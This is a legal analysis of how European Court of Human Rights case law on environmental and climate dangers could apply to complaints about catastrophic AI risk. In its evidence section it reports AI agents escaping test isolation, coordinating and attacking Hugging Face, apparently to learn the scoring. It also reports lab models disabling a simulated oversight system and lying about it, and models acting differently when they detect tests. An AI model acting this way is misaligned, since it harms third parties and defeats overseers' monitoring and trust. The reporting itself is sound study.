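In *Vilnes and Others v. Norway* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights considered a danger created by the working methods of private companies. The applicants were former North Sea divers whose employers used decompression tables, which set how quickly a diver returns to normal pressure, and treated them as business secrets. Decompressing too fast can injure a diver. The Court found a breach of Article 8 because the Norwegian authorities had not made sure that the divers received the information they needed to judge this risk. In *Cannavacciuolo*, the Court cited *Vilnes*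 for the principle that a state may have to provide information as well as give access to it.

Vilnes should help anyone who complains about a technology whose makers know far more about its risks than the public does. If a government could have made the companies disclose a danger, it probably can't excuse itself by saying it never had the information.

Publishing information may not be enough. Italy had published several health studies about Campania one by one, but the Court said that pollution on that scale called for a comprehensive and accessible strategy for informing the public. The Court ruled on this under Article 2, though it noted in the same judgment that the duties under Articles 2 and 8 largely overlap for dangerous activities.

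Finally, the people concerned must be able to take part effectively in the decision and have their arguments examined, though the state may design the procedure. The Court regards its own role in environmental policy as subsidiary, so it looks first at whether the decision-making process was adequate. Residents will therefore find it hard to win a case against a government that has commissioned studies, consulted them and answered their objections, even if they are right that the activity remains dangerous.

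### Aims and means

On climate change, the Grand Chamber gave states a reduced margin of appreciation over whether to commit to fighting it and what goals to set, but a wide margin over the means, including how to spend their resources and which policies to adopt.

In KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights narrowed states' margin of appreciation in setting climate goals because the threat is grave and may become irreversible, emissions cause harm across borders, and states have a poor record of dealing with the problem. It held that climate protection must therefore carry "considerable weight" against competing interests. The Court also relied on a general consensus about what was at stake and on the states' earlier acceptance of carbon neutrality as a goal.

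An applicant could try to extend the argument about gravity and irreversibility to other catastrophic dangers. The argument from consensus is harder to transfer, because European states have not agreed on a target for AI risk comparable to carbon neutrality. Judges reviewing a government's goals would have little to measure them against, and might well fall back on the wide margin of appreciation that states have in ordinary cases.

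The substantive duty is to adopt and apply measures that can reduce both the existing effects of climate change and future effects that may be irreversible. In principle, each state must reach net zero within about three decades. To decide whether a state has stayed within its margin, the Court examines whether the authorities had due regard to the need to:

1. set a date for carbon neutrality and quantify the emissions that remain until then, through a carbon budget or an equivalent method;
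2. set interim targets and pathways that can, in principle, meet the overall goals in time;
3. provide evidence that they have met the targets or are in the process of meeting them;
4. keep the targets up to date, with due diligence and on the best available evidence;
5. act in good time and in an appropriate and consistent manner when they make and implement laws and measures.

The Court assesses these points as a whole, so one shortcoming does not necessarily amount to a breach. States must also help people adapt to the most severe or imminent effects of climate change. The Court did not examine Switzerland's adaptation measures, because the country's failure to plan its emissions cuts properly was enough for a breach.

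Swiss law had required a 20% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2020. The government's own 2009 assessment had found that industrialised countries needed to cut theirs by 25 to 40%, and Switzerland missed even its 20% target, with an average reduction of around 11% between 2013 and 2020. In June 2021 voters rejected a new law in a referendum. Parliament filled part of the gap with a target for 2021 to 2024, but a further Climate Act set interim targets only from 2031, which left 2025 to 2030 unregulated. That Act also left the concrete measures for later and had not come into force when the Court adopted its judgment.

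The government said that voters had objected to the proposed means, not to the goal of cutting emissions. The judges answered that the gap in the law existed regardless of how a country organises its legislation. So a state cannot avoid its duty under Article 8 by pointing out that a bill failed.

The judges found a breach because Switzerland's planning had gaps and it had missed its emissions target, but they never decided how much it should have cut. This makes the reduced margin less intrusive than it sounds. It also makes the judgment easier to comply with, since a government can fill a gap in its targets without doing much more about the danger.

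### The duty to assess a danger in advance

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Greenpeace Nordic and Others v. Norway* (2025) concerned a government that had climate goals but had not fully examined the effects of one decision. In 2016 the Norwegian petroleum ministry granted ten licences to thirteen companies to explore for oil and gas in the Barents Sea. Greenpeace Nordic, Young Friends of the Earth and six individuals complained that the authorities had not properly assessed how this would affect the climate.

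Before Norway's parliament opened the south-east Barents Sea to the oil and gas industry in 2013, officials commissioned twenty-four studies and consulted the public twice. But the resulting report did not distinguish between emissions from burning the oil and gas in Norway and emissions from burning it abroad. During the consultation, critics said that the authorities knew too little about the climate effects to decide. The ministry replied that it knew enough to open the area and could follow up those effects later in its management plans.

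The case raised a problem of causation, because exploration does not always lead to extraction and the companies would need further permits before they could produce anything. The Court held that this did not break the link with climate change, because exploration in Norway was a legal and practical precondition for extraction, according to *Climate change ECtHR and CJEU Case-Law*, a factsheet by the European Court of Human Rights and the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights, last updated in February 2026. The six individuals did not qualify as victims, but both organisations had standing, even though Greenpeace Nordic has supporters and donors rather than members.

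The judges then set out a duty they had not previously stated for climate change. Before a state authorises a potentially dangerous activity that could expose people to serious effects of climate change, it must carry out an adequate, timely and comprehensive environmental impact assessment, in good faith and on the best available science. For a petroleum project, the assessment must at least quantify the expected greenhouse gas emissions. The authorities must also check whether the project is compatible with their national and international climate obligations. They must consult an informed public while all options are still open and the pollution can realistically be prevented.

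The process that led to the 2016 licences did not fully meet this standard. The authorities had put off examining the climate effects. They left emissions from exported oil and gas to general climate policy or to a later stage, when a company submits its plan for development and operation. The Court also noted that officials could sometimes waive the assessment at that later stage, and that frequent waivers could defeat its purpose.

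Yet the Court found no breach of Article 8, because it was satisfied that Norway would carry out a full assessment before anyone extracted oil or gas. According to the European Court of Human Rights and the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights, the Court relied on three developments. Norway's Supreme Court had said that the constitution obliged the authorities to refuse a development plan if climate and environmental considerations required it. In May 2025, the court of the European Free Trade Association had advised that national courts must undo the unlawful consequences of an incomplete assessment. The government had also given an official assurance that it would assess emissions from both production and combustion.

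All of this happened after the ministry had granted the licences. Heri and Jamali (2025) report in *Fossil Fuel Litigation Goes to Strasbourg* that the judges were unanimous. The result makes some sense, because the feared harm had not occurred and could not occur without a further decision, which the organisations could challenge when it was made. But the ruling lets a government authorise the early stages of a dangerous project on an incomplete assessment and correct the procedure while the case is pending.

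How much that matters depends on the technology. The Norwegian ministry expected production in a new area to start only after ten to fifteen years, which leaves plenty of time for a second assessment. The Court's reasoning would be much less convincing for an activity that moves from approval to use within months, or one that can do serious harm while its developer is still testing it. An applicant in such a case could accept what the Court said about Norway and still argue that her government has no later stage at which to correct its mistake.

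### No right to a chosen measure

Three weeks after the Norwegian judgment, the Court decided *Fliegenschnee*, the Austrian fossil fuel case. Three individuals and an environmental association had asked the minister for digital and economic affairs to ban the sale of fossil fuels or take equally effective measures. She refused because she had no power to take such measures. A regional administrative court and the Constitutional Court agreed with her, as Verfassungsblog recounts.

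The individuals lacked victim status. According to the European Court of Human Rights and European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights, the Court left open whether the association had standing and rejected its complaint as manifestly ill-founded. Verfassungsblog wrongly criticises the Court for denying the association standing as well.

The judges held that Article 8 does not entitle an applicant to a particular mitigation measure from a particular state body under a law of the applicant's choosing. This follows from the wide margin of appreciation that states have in choosing their means. If Switzerland could choose how to cut its emissions, so could Austria, and a ban on selling fossil fuels is only one way to do it.

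The association also had not explained how Austria's overall framework of goals and rules fell short of the requirements in KlimaSeniorinnen, beyond citing a finding by the Austrian Environment Agency. It did not claim that it had tried any other remedy in Austria or that none was available, and the Court gave particular weight to that omission.

According to ECHR Blog's *Learning from Inadmissibility* (2025), the decision rules out fossil fuel bans based on human rights. That is right if an applicant asks for a ban as such. It is less clear what the Court would do if an applicant proved that a state's whole framework was inadequate and that only a ban could repair it. The Court did not have to consider this, and it decided the case without asking the Austrian government to respond to the complaint.

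In light of Fliegenschnee, an applicant who demands that her government stop companies from training the most powerful AI systems would probably fail. She would do better to complain that the state has no adequate system for assessing and controlling the danger, and to accept that the government may choose a remedy other than a moratorium.

States have a similarly wide choice of means under Article 2, as Italy did in Cannavacciuolo. An applicant who could rely on the right to life would therefore be no more likely to obtain the particular ban she wanted.

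### Emergencies and deaths

One difference between the articles matters only in an emergency, when Article 15 lets a government suspend Article 8 but hardly ever Article 2.

A state's power to suspend Article 8 in an emergency would not affect most complaints about a failure to prevent a disaster, because a government that ignored a danger in peacetime can hardly argue that an emergency forced it to do so. The power could change the result if a government lifted safety rules during a war, for instance so that companies could supply the army with AI systems faster. The government might then suspend Article 8 and argue that the war strictly required this. It would have no such defence to a complaint under Article 2, although the judges would still take account of what the authorities could realistically have done in wartime.

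Article 2 also requires a state to hold an effective official investigation when it may bear responsibility for a death. The duty can also arise when a person narrowly survives, as in Tănase. An applicant can complain about a poor investigation even if she cannot prove that the state could have prevented the death. Article 8 sometimes requires an investigation too, but it contains no general duty to investigate deaths.

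This makes no difference to someone who complains before anyone has been hurt, but it would matter a great deal after a first fatal incident. If an AI system had contributed to deaths at a hospital, an official inquiry might be the only way for the families to learn what the developer had known, and its findings could support later complaints about the risk of a larger disaster. Even then, the European Court of Human Rights might not rule on a complaint about the investigation. In Cannavacciuolo, one applicant made such a complaint under Article 2, but the Court considered that it had already dealt with the main legal questions and gave no separate ruling.

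The duty to investigate deaths is distinct from the duty to investigate a danger. Italy had neglected the second duty in Campania. The Court required an investigation of the danger under Article 2, but the studies it requires under Article 8 serve the same purpose.

### What the Court orders

The remedies in recent cases seem at first to favour Article 2 strongly. In Cannavacciuolo, the European Court of Human Rights used its pilot-judgment procedure, in which it identifies a structural problem behind many similar complaints and indicates how the state should solve it. The Court gave Italy two years from the date the judgment became final, which is until the end of April 2027.

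By then, Italy must have a comprehensive strategy for the polluted area, with short-, medium- and long-term timetables and a statement of the resources needed. The strategy must cover testing for contamination, research into its effects on health, decontamination, and action against illegal dumping and burning. Italy must also set up a single public platform for information about the pollution and an independent body, with members from outside the state authorities, to monitor progress.

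The Court also postponed its decision on compensation. It said the outcome might depend on how the Committee of Ministers judged Italy's response, which gives the government a financial reason to comply. Meanwhile, it put on hold any similar complaints it had not yet notified Italy about.

Applicants who won under Article 8 received much less. The residents near the Salerno foundry in L.F. received neither a pilot judgment nor compensation for what they had suffered. In KlimaSeniorinnen, the European Court of Human Rights said it was "unable to be detailed or prescriptive" because the issues were complex and Switzerland had a wide choice of means.

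But the choice of article does not explain this contrast very well. The Court justified the pilot procedure on the grounds that the pollution had persisted, Italy had systemically failed to deal with it, many people were affected and they needed help urgently. None of these reasons depends on the right to life, and the Court has used the procedure for other rights, including property in *Broniowski v. Poland* (2004), the case that established it.

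The applicants' requests also played a part. One group in Cannavacciuolo asked for a pilot judgment. The Swiss applicants said that the Court should not specify measures, and asked it only to indicate that Switzerland must do whatever was needed to cut its emissions by at least 40% by 2030 and become carbon neutral by 2050. The Court did not indicate even that, so their request explains only some of its restraint.

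A court can write detailed orders more easily when a state has already started on a solution. Much of what the Court ordered Italy to do was finish, combine and supervise work that the authorities had begun after 2013. For a danger that no government yet knows how to control, judges would have less existing work to draw on, whichever article they applied. They would also have trouble checking the results. Judge Eicke, dissenting in KlimaSeniorinnen, pointed out that Switzerland's latest report under the UN climate treaty ran to 297 pages and that a team of 21 experts had reviewed an earlier submission. He doubted that either the Court or the Committee of Ministers could carry out a similar review.

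A complaint about AI under Article 8 would therefore probably end in a declaration with few instructions for the state, but relying on Article 2 would not by itself change that. The applicant would have a better chance of a detailed order if many people had brought similar complaints and she could show a long record of official inaction.

### Whether Article 2 is more demanding

Lawyers often assume, with some reason, that the right to life in Article 2 imposes stricter duties than Article 8. Article 2 protects a person's most basic interest, and it lacks Article 8's general permission for states to limit the right for the sake of the economy. In Cannavacciuolo, the European Court of Human Rights also described the purpose of regulation under Article 2 as effective deterrence against threats to life, which suggests a larger role for criminal penalties.

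The European Court of Human Rights itself puts less weight on the difference between Articles 2 and 8. In KlimaSeniorinnen, it said that the principles under the two articles are similar "to a very large extent". Earlier cases fit this view, since the Court found that Malta had breached both articles in Brincat and that Russia had breached both in Kolyadenko.

Article 8 has even produced the stricter review of states' goals. The Court reduced the state's margin of appreciation under Article 8 in KlimaSeniorinnen, whereas it gave Italy wide latitude under Article 2 in Cannavacciuolo. The burden of proof does not differ consistently between the articles either. Italy lost because it had not shown that it did all the Court could have required, and the Austrian association lost because it had not shown what was wrong with Austria's policies. But Switzerland lost under Article 8 partly because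 it failed to persuade the judges that it could manage without a carbon budget. Whichever article applies, the state seems to bear more of the burden once the applicant has identified a serious gap.

Whether the Court uses Article 2 or Article 8 makes little difference to a state's duties on regulation, enforcement, studies and public information. A judgment that a state has failed to protect life may embarrass a government more than one about private life, and Judge Serghides would add that an applicant is entitled to an answer on each right she invokes. But a government that has no rules for a dangerous industry, or never enforces the rules it has, will probably lose under either article.

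Relying on Article 8 instead of Article 2 is most likely to change the result when the court balances competing interests. Suppose a government licenses a company to run a system with a small chance of causing a fatal accident. Further safeguards would make an accident much less likely but delay a valuable medical product by two years. Under Article 8, the government can argue that the product's benefits outweigh the extra risk, and the judges will examine whether it struck a fair balance. In the Milford Haven case, the judges looked only for a "manifest error" in how the authorities had weighed the interests.

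Under Article 2, the Court considers whether the state did all that could have been required of it to prevent an avoidable risk to life. The government would have to explain why the Court could not reasonably require the safeguards. It could cite their cost, because the Court accepts that authorities have limited resources. It would find it harder to rely on the benefits to other people of avoiding delay. No judgment has properly tested this for a lawful and useful industry that poses a risk of disaster, and Cannavacciuolo could not, because it concerned illegal waste dumping.

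This difference matters for AI because governments will almost certainly defend a permissive policy by citing the technology's economic and medical benefits. The applicant's best reply under Article 8 is that a grave and irreversible danger must carry considerable weight in the balance, as it did in the climate case. If the judges agreed, she would lose little without Article 2. If they instead treated the danger like the risk from the gas terminals, a government that had studied it and followed a fair procedure could allow it to continue for the sake of those benefits.

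## How the evidence on catastrophic AI risk compares with the evidence the Court has accepted

An applicant has to persuade the judges that the danger of AI exists before they can give it considerable weight. The Swiss women did this easily because Switzerland did not dispute the science of climate change. A government defending its AI policy could dispute much more of the evidence.

### What persuaded the Court on climate change

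The European Court of Human Rights normally requires proof "beyond reasonable doubt", but it applies this standard flexibly. An applicant can meet it with inferences that are strong, clear and consistent with each other. The Court may also relax the burden of proof if only the government has access to the relevant information.

In KlimaSeniorinnen, the Court found "sufficiently reliable indications" that humans are changing the climate and that this seriously threatens Convention rights, now and in the future. It accepted that states know about the danger and can take effective measures against it, that the risks will be lower if warming stays within 1.5°C and states act urgently, and that the world is not yet doing enough to meet that limit.

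The judges relied mainly on reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for the science. They valued these reports because independent experts prepare them using a rigorous method for choosing literature, reviewing and approving the text, and correcting errors. Neither Switzerland nor any of the eight governments that intervened in the case challenged the findings.

The judges also had evidence that the harm had begun, especially among vulnerable groups. Governments had acknowledged the danger in their policies, and Switzerland's environment office regularly issued warnings about it. States had joined the Paris Agreement, which gave the judges a temperature goal to measure national plans against.

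The Court did not say that every applicant needs all of this evidence, and Hardy and Maile's claim came within Article 8 with much less. But an applicant who fears a disaster that could affect everybody is asking for a ruling closer to the climate judgment, so a government will compare her evidence with the evidence in that case.

### What the scientists agree on

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest equivalent to an IPCC assessment for AI. More than 100 experts contributed, and at least ten parties to the Convention, including France, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, nominated members of an advisory panel. But the panel gave only technical feedback, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. A government could therefore nominate an expert and still reject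 the findings.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) may eventually carry more authority. According to the United Nations, the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies. Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, says the panel's co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for governments. The next report should appear in time for a meeting in May 2027. One co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also chaired the International AI Safety Report, so a government could question whether the two reports independently confirm each other.

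The applicant faces a larger difficulty because experts disagree about the most extreme danger. Bengio and colleagues define a loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts think this could plausibly end in human extinction. Others think that implausible, because they expect either that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that people monitoring them will notice dangerous behaviour and stop it. Bengio and colleagues considered research published before December 2025 and judged that the systems of that time lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control, though the systems were improving in relevant areas.

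According to Rudaw, the UN panel warned in July 2026 that there is no scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control. This warning would not prove much in court, because there could be no guarantee even if the risk were very small.

Surveys of researchers have a similar weakness. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. An applicant could use this to show that her fear is not eccentric. But a survey does not show how researchers arrived at their estimates or whether those estimates are any good.

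The Court does not require certainty, and in the climate case it relied partly on a medium-confidence finding about heat deaths. But nobody in that case doubted that heat can kill people, whereas some AI experts doubt that a catastrophic loss of control is possible. The precautionary reasoning in Tătar and Cannavacciuolo does not help much with this doubt, because those cases concerned cyanide and toxic waste, which were known dangers.

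An applicant can avoid part of this problem by choosing a narrower risk. Bengio and colleagues consider the evidence robust for some present risks, including those to cybersecurity, but say that the evidence for dangers from future AI systems comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

### Harm that has already occurred

Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and attackers associated with states already use general-purpose AI in their operations against real computer systems. They also report that in one competition an AI agent (a system that can carry out a series of actions with little human supervision) found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

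The amount of harm AI has added is harder to establish. Several kinds of cyberattack have increased, but better detection may explain part of the increase. So far, AI has mainly let attackers use existing methods faster or on a larger scale. Defenders use the same tools to find and repair weaknesses, and Bengio and colleagues do not know whether attackers or defenders will gain more. An applicant could prove that AI contributes to cyberattacks without being able to prove that it caused a particular one.

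In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Four days later, OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its August technical report. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigated separately and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored.

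This is good evidence about capability because the target was a real company with its own defences. It is also evidence about control, because the agents acted outside the limits of the test and a leading developer took more than a week to recognise what its own systems were doing. A government that relied on the February assessment of what AI could do would have to explain why the assessment still held after July.

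But the incident was an attack on computer systems, so it is not evidence that AI has killed anyone. It was also not a loss of control as Bengio and colleagues define it, because OpenAI could still act to contain the agents once it knew about them. Legally, the incident is most useful as an earlier accident, like the spill in Tătar. But that spill left traces in the area where the applicants lived, and a break-in at a software company has no comparable link to anyone's home or health. An applicant would need further evidence that agents with similar abilities could, for example, shut down her hospital.

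Laboratory experiments also provide evidence about control. Bengio and colleagues describe models that were told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight system, and then made false statements about what they had done. The experimenters had set up conditions that encouraged this, and models that behave this way usually fail at something basic or get caught.

Testing has become less reliable because models more often detect that they are being tested and may behave differently in real use. A passed safety test therefore gives a government less reassurance than it once did. The applicant could compare this with Campania, where the Court refused to let Italy benefit from missing evidence. The comparison works only if the government has failed to investigate, since a state that has commissioned thorough tests is not at fault merely because the results are hard to interpret.

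### Biological weapons

Everybody accepts that a pathogen can kill people on a large scale, but experts dispute how much AI helps someone who wants to make a biological weapon.

Some of the worrying evidence concerns biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which OpenAI's o3 model did better than 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. One study found that people using AI without such safeguards did substantially better than people with only the internet at tasks that stood in for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies found little or no effect, but they were small and used weaker models.

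Hong and colleagues (February 2026) found contrary evidence in a randomised trial of novices in a biology laboratory, where 5.2% of those with AI help succeeded, against 6.6% of those without it. A government would rightly emphasise this result. Answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it, and some experts argue that equipment, regulated materials and practical skill remain serious obstacles for novices.

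The trial does not settle the matter, though. Hong and colleagues used models from mid-2025, which newer ones have since overtaken. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. The participants were also novices, so the trial provides little evidence about whether AI could help trained biologists do something they could not do alone.

Better evidence will be difficult to get. Researchers who study catastrophic AI risk directly risk breaking national security laws or publishing dangerous information, so they often test harmless tasks instead. Governments also keep some relevant data secret. The Court's flexibility about proof could help an applicant if her own government holds the information, but it would help her less if the information belongs to a company abroad.

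### What governments have acknowledged

In the climate case, the governments had practically conceded the danger before anyone sued them. Some governments have made similar statements about AI. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, governments at a summit in Britain recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Druzin and colleagues note that Oliver Dowden, then the British deputy prime minister, told the UN General Assembly in September 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

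These statements would make it difficult for a British government to argue that it was unaware of the danger, especially as its AI Security Institute provided the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report. But a government can accept that a catastrophe is possible and still deny that it is likely enough to require new laws. Switzerland was in a weaker position because it had accepted in its own policy that climate change was urgent and was harming people's lives and health.

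The European Court of Human Rights also relied on the fact that states were "in control of the causes" of climate change. It is less obvious that European states control the causes of catastrophic AI harm. Two countries hold roughly 90% of the computing power behind the leading AI systems, according to *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (The Next Web, 2026). These are presumably the United States and China, neither of which is a party to the Convention.

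A European government could not excuse itself by pointing to what other states do, because the Court has rejected that defence. The Court said a state is responsible if reasonable measures it failed to take "could have had a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating ...". A country without a major AI developer may be unable to prevent someone from building a dangerous system, but it can regulate the systems companies offer on its territory and make its hospitals and power grid harder to attack.

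Stoyanova (2025), in *In Search for the Content of States' Positive Obligations*, points out that the judges never returned to this "real prospect" test when they assessed what Switzerland had done. They had separated four questions of causation: whether emissions change the climate, whether climate change affects human rights, whether a state's failures affect particular people, and how much responsibility one state among many bears. In her view, the answers made little difference to the finding of a breach, partly because the Court defined the state's duty by reference to an abstract aim.

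If she is right, an applicant in an AI case might not need to prove much about causation either. But the judges were able to require so little proof because states had already agreed on an aim. Without an agreed aim, the applicant would have to show what difference a particular measure would make.

### Whether any law supplies a measurable goal

The most obvious place to look for such an aim is the Council of Europe's own treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law, adopted in May 2024. Druzin and colleagues call it the first legally binding international treaty to address the risks of AI. It requires activities throughout the life of an AI system to be consistent with human rights. Article 16 also requires each party to assess whether it needs a moratorium, a ban or other measures for uses of AI that it considers incompatible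 with human rights.

An applicant could use Article 16 to argue that her government must at least consider the question. But the treaty leaves the answer to the government, and its drafters deliberately stated its principles "at a high level of generality". Druzin and colleagues note that it does not specifically address existential risk. The treaty would count for more against a state that has ratified it, because in the climate case the Court emphasised commitments that states had voluntarily accepted.

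The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is more specific. It imposes extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", broadly meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. These companies must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act's recitals mention problems of human control, help with making weapons, and models that copy themselves. EU member states can therefore hardly claim they have never considered these dangers, although Druzin and colleagues are right that the Act does not directly address human extinction. The Act is of limited use against parties to the Convention outside the EU, such as Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

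The Act, as adopted, presumes that a model belongs in the stricter category if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This threshold helps decide which companies have the extra duties, but it does not set a level of safety they must reach.

Carbon neutrality works as a goal because scientists can estimate how much warming a given quantity of emissions will cause, and officials can count the emissions. Nobody has a comparable measure for AI. Bengio and colleagues say it is still hard to tell when a model is likely enough to undermine human control to justify mandatory safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025, and some of these set levels of dangerous capability at which a model needs more protection. A court could refer to those levels, but it would then let the companies define what counts as safe.

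An applicant could propose a procedural goal instead, for instance that by a certain date an independent body must examine every model above the EU threshold before its release. Judges could check whether a government had met this goal, but they would learn much less about the danger from it than from an emissions target, because models could become more dangerous each year even if a state had every one examined.

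### Legal argument on human rights and catastrophic AI risk

Druzin and colleagues, three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that states already have a duty to regulate AI because of the risk of human extinction. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Precaution is a general principle of international law, so a lack of scientific certainty does not justify delay where the harm may be irreversible.
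2. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats of any origin, which would include an AI system that nobody controls.
3. This duty does not depend on proof that the threat is imminent.
4. States must therefore assess the risk and regulate AI even though scientists do not agree on how large it is.

The third step is the weakest for a complaint in Strasbourg. To support it, Druzin and colleagues cite cases including Kolyadenko and Tătar as examples of a duty to protect life from dangers that had not yet materialised. But the flood in Kolyadenko had already happened, and the Court decided Tătar under Article 8, so Tătar supports a claim about private life better than one about the right to life.

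They also rely on the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors a different treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Committee requires states to respond to "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, a lower threshold than imminence. However, the European Court of Human Rights said in KlimaSeniorinnen that other bodies' interpretations of similar treaties do not bind it.

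The UN Human Rights Committee's decision in *Daniel Billy v. Australia* (2022) is more helpful to someone relying on Article 8 than to someone relying on the right to life. The applicants, who lived on low-lying islands in the Torres Strait, complained about climate change and rising seas. The Committee did not find a breach of the right to life, partly because Australia still had ten to fifteen years to protect the islands. It did find a breach of the right to private life, family and home, which is the equivalent of Article 8 in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

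Critics of regulation would reject the first step as well. McGinnis, whom Druzin and colleagues quote, argues that the benefits of AI are certain but experts do not agree that it poses an existential risk, so regulation to address that risk should wait until regulators know more. Druzin and colleagues reply by citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, a well-known critic of the precautionary principle who still accepts it for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. Sunstein's exception fits loss of control fairly well, but it is a principle for regulators who have decided to act. A court that ordered an unwilling government to follow it would be going much further.

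Druzin and colleagues wrote that the literature had a gap on whether states must address AI as an existential risk. Arguments about Article 8 appear to be even rarer. Druzin and colleagues mention privacy among the rights that AI affects, but they treat the right to life as the source of the others. The Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, a guide to applying the two treaties to AI, covers positive obligations in general terms, such as the duty to adopt legislation and apply it effectively.

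Stoyanova suggests that the Court's new approach to standing could matter in other areas where harm has many causes that are hard to separate. She leaves that question for separate study and does not discuss AI. An applicant relying on Article 8 would therefore have to build most of the argument from the environmental cases.

### The risks with the strongest evidence

The evidence on cyberattacks against essential services comes closest to what the Court has accepted. Experts agree that AI can help with such attacks and that criminals and states already use it for this. The July incident showed that AI agents can break into a real company's systems without being told to attack it. The applicant can also name the services she depends on, much as Hardy and Maile could name the terminals. She would still lack proof of serious harm to health on the scale that the judges had for heatwaves.

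There is strong evidence that pathogens are dangerous, but the evidence on how much AI adds to that danger is mixed. This may be enough for Article 8 if the Court reasons as it did about Milford Haven, where it did not require an estimate of how likely an accident was. The applicant's case would be much stronger if a public authority in her own country had concluded that a particular model could give dangerous help. A developer's statement that it could not rule this out is weaker evidence, because the developer may just be being cautious.

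Loss of control has the weakest evidence for a court, since experts still disagree about whether such a catastrophe is possible. The evidence is also changing quickly. The attack on Hugging Face came only five months after the assessment that AI systems lacked the necessary abilities. If a complaint spent several years in national courts, the evidence would have changed by the time it reached Strasbourg.

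## Three AI complaints taken through both articles

The three complaints below are invented, and the Court has never ruled on one like them. One concerns a state that has set no binding limits on the AI developer it hosts, another concerns a hospital with an insecure network, and the third concerns a leak of health records. The outcomes are predictions based on the environmental cases and a Finnish case about patient data, and there is a serious argument against each.

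All three applicants must choose the right state and go through its courts before applying to the European Court of Human Rights. The best guide to both requirements is the Court's decision in *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024), in which six young people living in Portugal complained about climate change.

### Which state has to answer

After the applicants withdrew their complaint against Ukraine because of the war, 32 states remained. Nobody disputed that Portugal had jurisdiction over people who lived there. For the other 31, the applicants needed an exception to the rule that a state answers only for what happens on its own territory. The Court recognises two main exceptions, which apply when a state controls an area abroad, usually through military action, or when its agents have authority or control over a person abroad, for instance by holding them in custody.

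Neither exception applied, so the applicants proposed that a state should also have jurisdiction over people abroad if it controls their "Convention interests". On this view, a state that lets its industries emit greenhouse gases would owe duties to everyone whose life or health those gases affect.

The judges agreed that states have ultimate control over emissions from their territory, that these emissions harm people abroad who have no say in the state's democratic process, and that climate change is a "truly existential" problem. But they held that a state must control the person, not just her interests. Otherwise almost anyone in the world who suffered from climate change could bring a claim against any party to the Convention. They added that a state does not have to apply the Convention to people outside its jurisdiction just because an issue is very serious.

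That last point is discouraging for people who fear an AI catastrophe, because they usually argue that the size of the danger justifies exceptional treatment. A resident of Belgium who fears a model built in France cannot bring a claim against France just because the model might kill her. The fact that both countries belong to the EU would not help her, since the judges rejected an argument based on EU citizenship.

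The Belgian resident could reply that the European Court of Human Rights confined its reasoning to climate change and left aside other cases, such as "more localised transboundary environmental harm". The Court also stressed that emissions come from countless ordinary activities and that their effects are hard to trace. An AI model, by contrast, has an identifiable developer, and investigators may be able to trace an attack to the model. But this reply addresses only the worry about unlimited claims. France would still have no control over her. Verfassungsblog called the climate ruling dismaying at first glance but predictable from earlier cases, and a ruling against her would be equally predictable.

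Article 2 has a small advantage over Article 8 on jurisdiction. Opening a criminal investigation into a death abroad may be enough to bring the victim's relatives within a state's jurisdiction, and the state must then investigate properly. After a disaster caused by a French model, a Belgian family might therefore be able to complain about a poor French inquiry, even though they could not complain that France had failed to regulate the developer. The Court has developed this exception only for the duty to investigate deaths under Article 2.

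Nobody can bring a complaint against the United States or China in Strasbourg, even for harm suffered in Europe, because neither is a party to the Convention.

### Systems built abroad and used at home

The Belgian resident can still complain about Belgium. Under the climate cases, each state answers for its own share. If that rule also applies to AI, Belgium could not defeat her complaint just by pointing out that the model came from California.

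Belgium's duties would depend on what it can control. It can set conditions an American company must meet before selling a model to Belgian hospitals or power companies, though it cannot order the company to stop training the model. It can also stop public bodies from using a model that nobody has tested properly, make the operators of essential services repair known weaknesses and report attacks, and tell the public what it knows about the danger. The duties the Court has developed under Article 8 on regulation, enforcement, studies and information could cover all of this, although Belgium would have a wide choice of measures.

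EU law has a precedent for imposing conditions on foreign companies. A joint factsheet by the European Court of Human Rights and the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights describes a 2011 ruling by the EU's own court on airlines from outside the EU. An EU directive required these airlines to surrender emission allowances for the whole of each flight to or from a European airport, including the part outside Europe. The EU court upheld the scheme, saying that the EU may choose to permit a commercial activity on its territory only if operators meet its environmental criteria.

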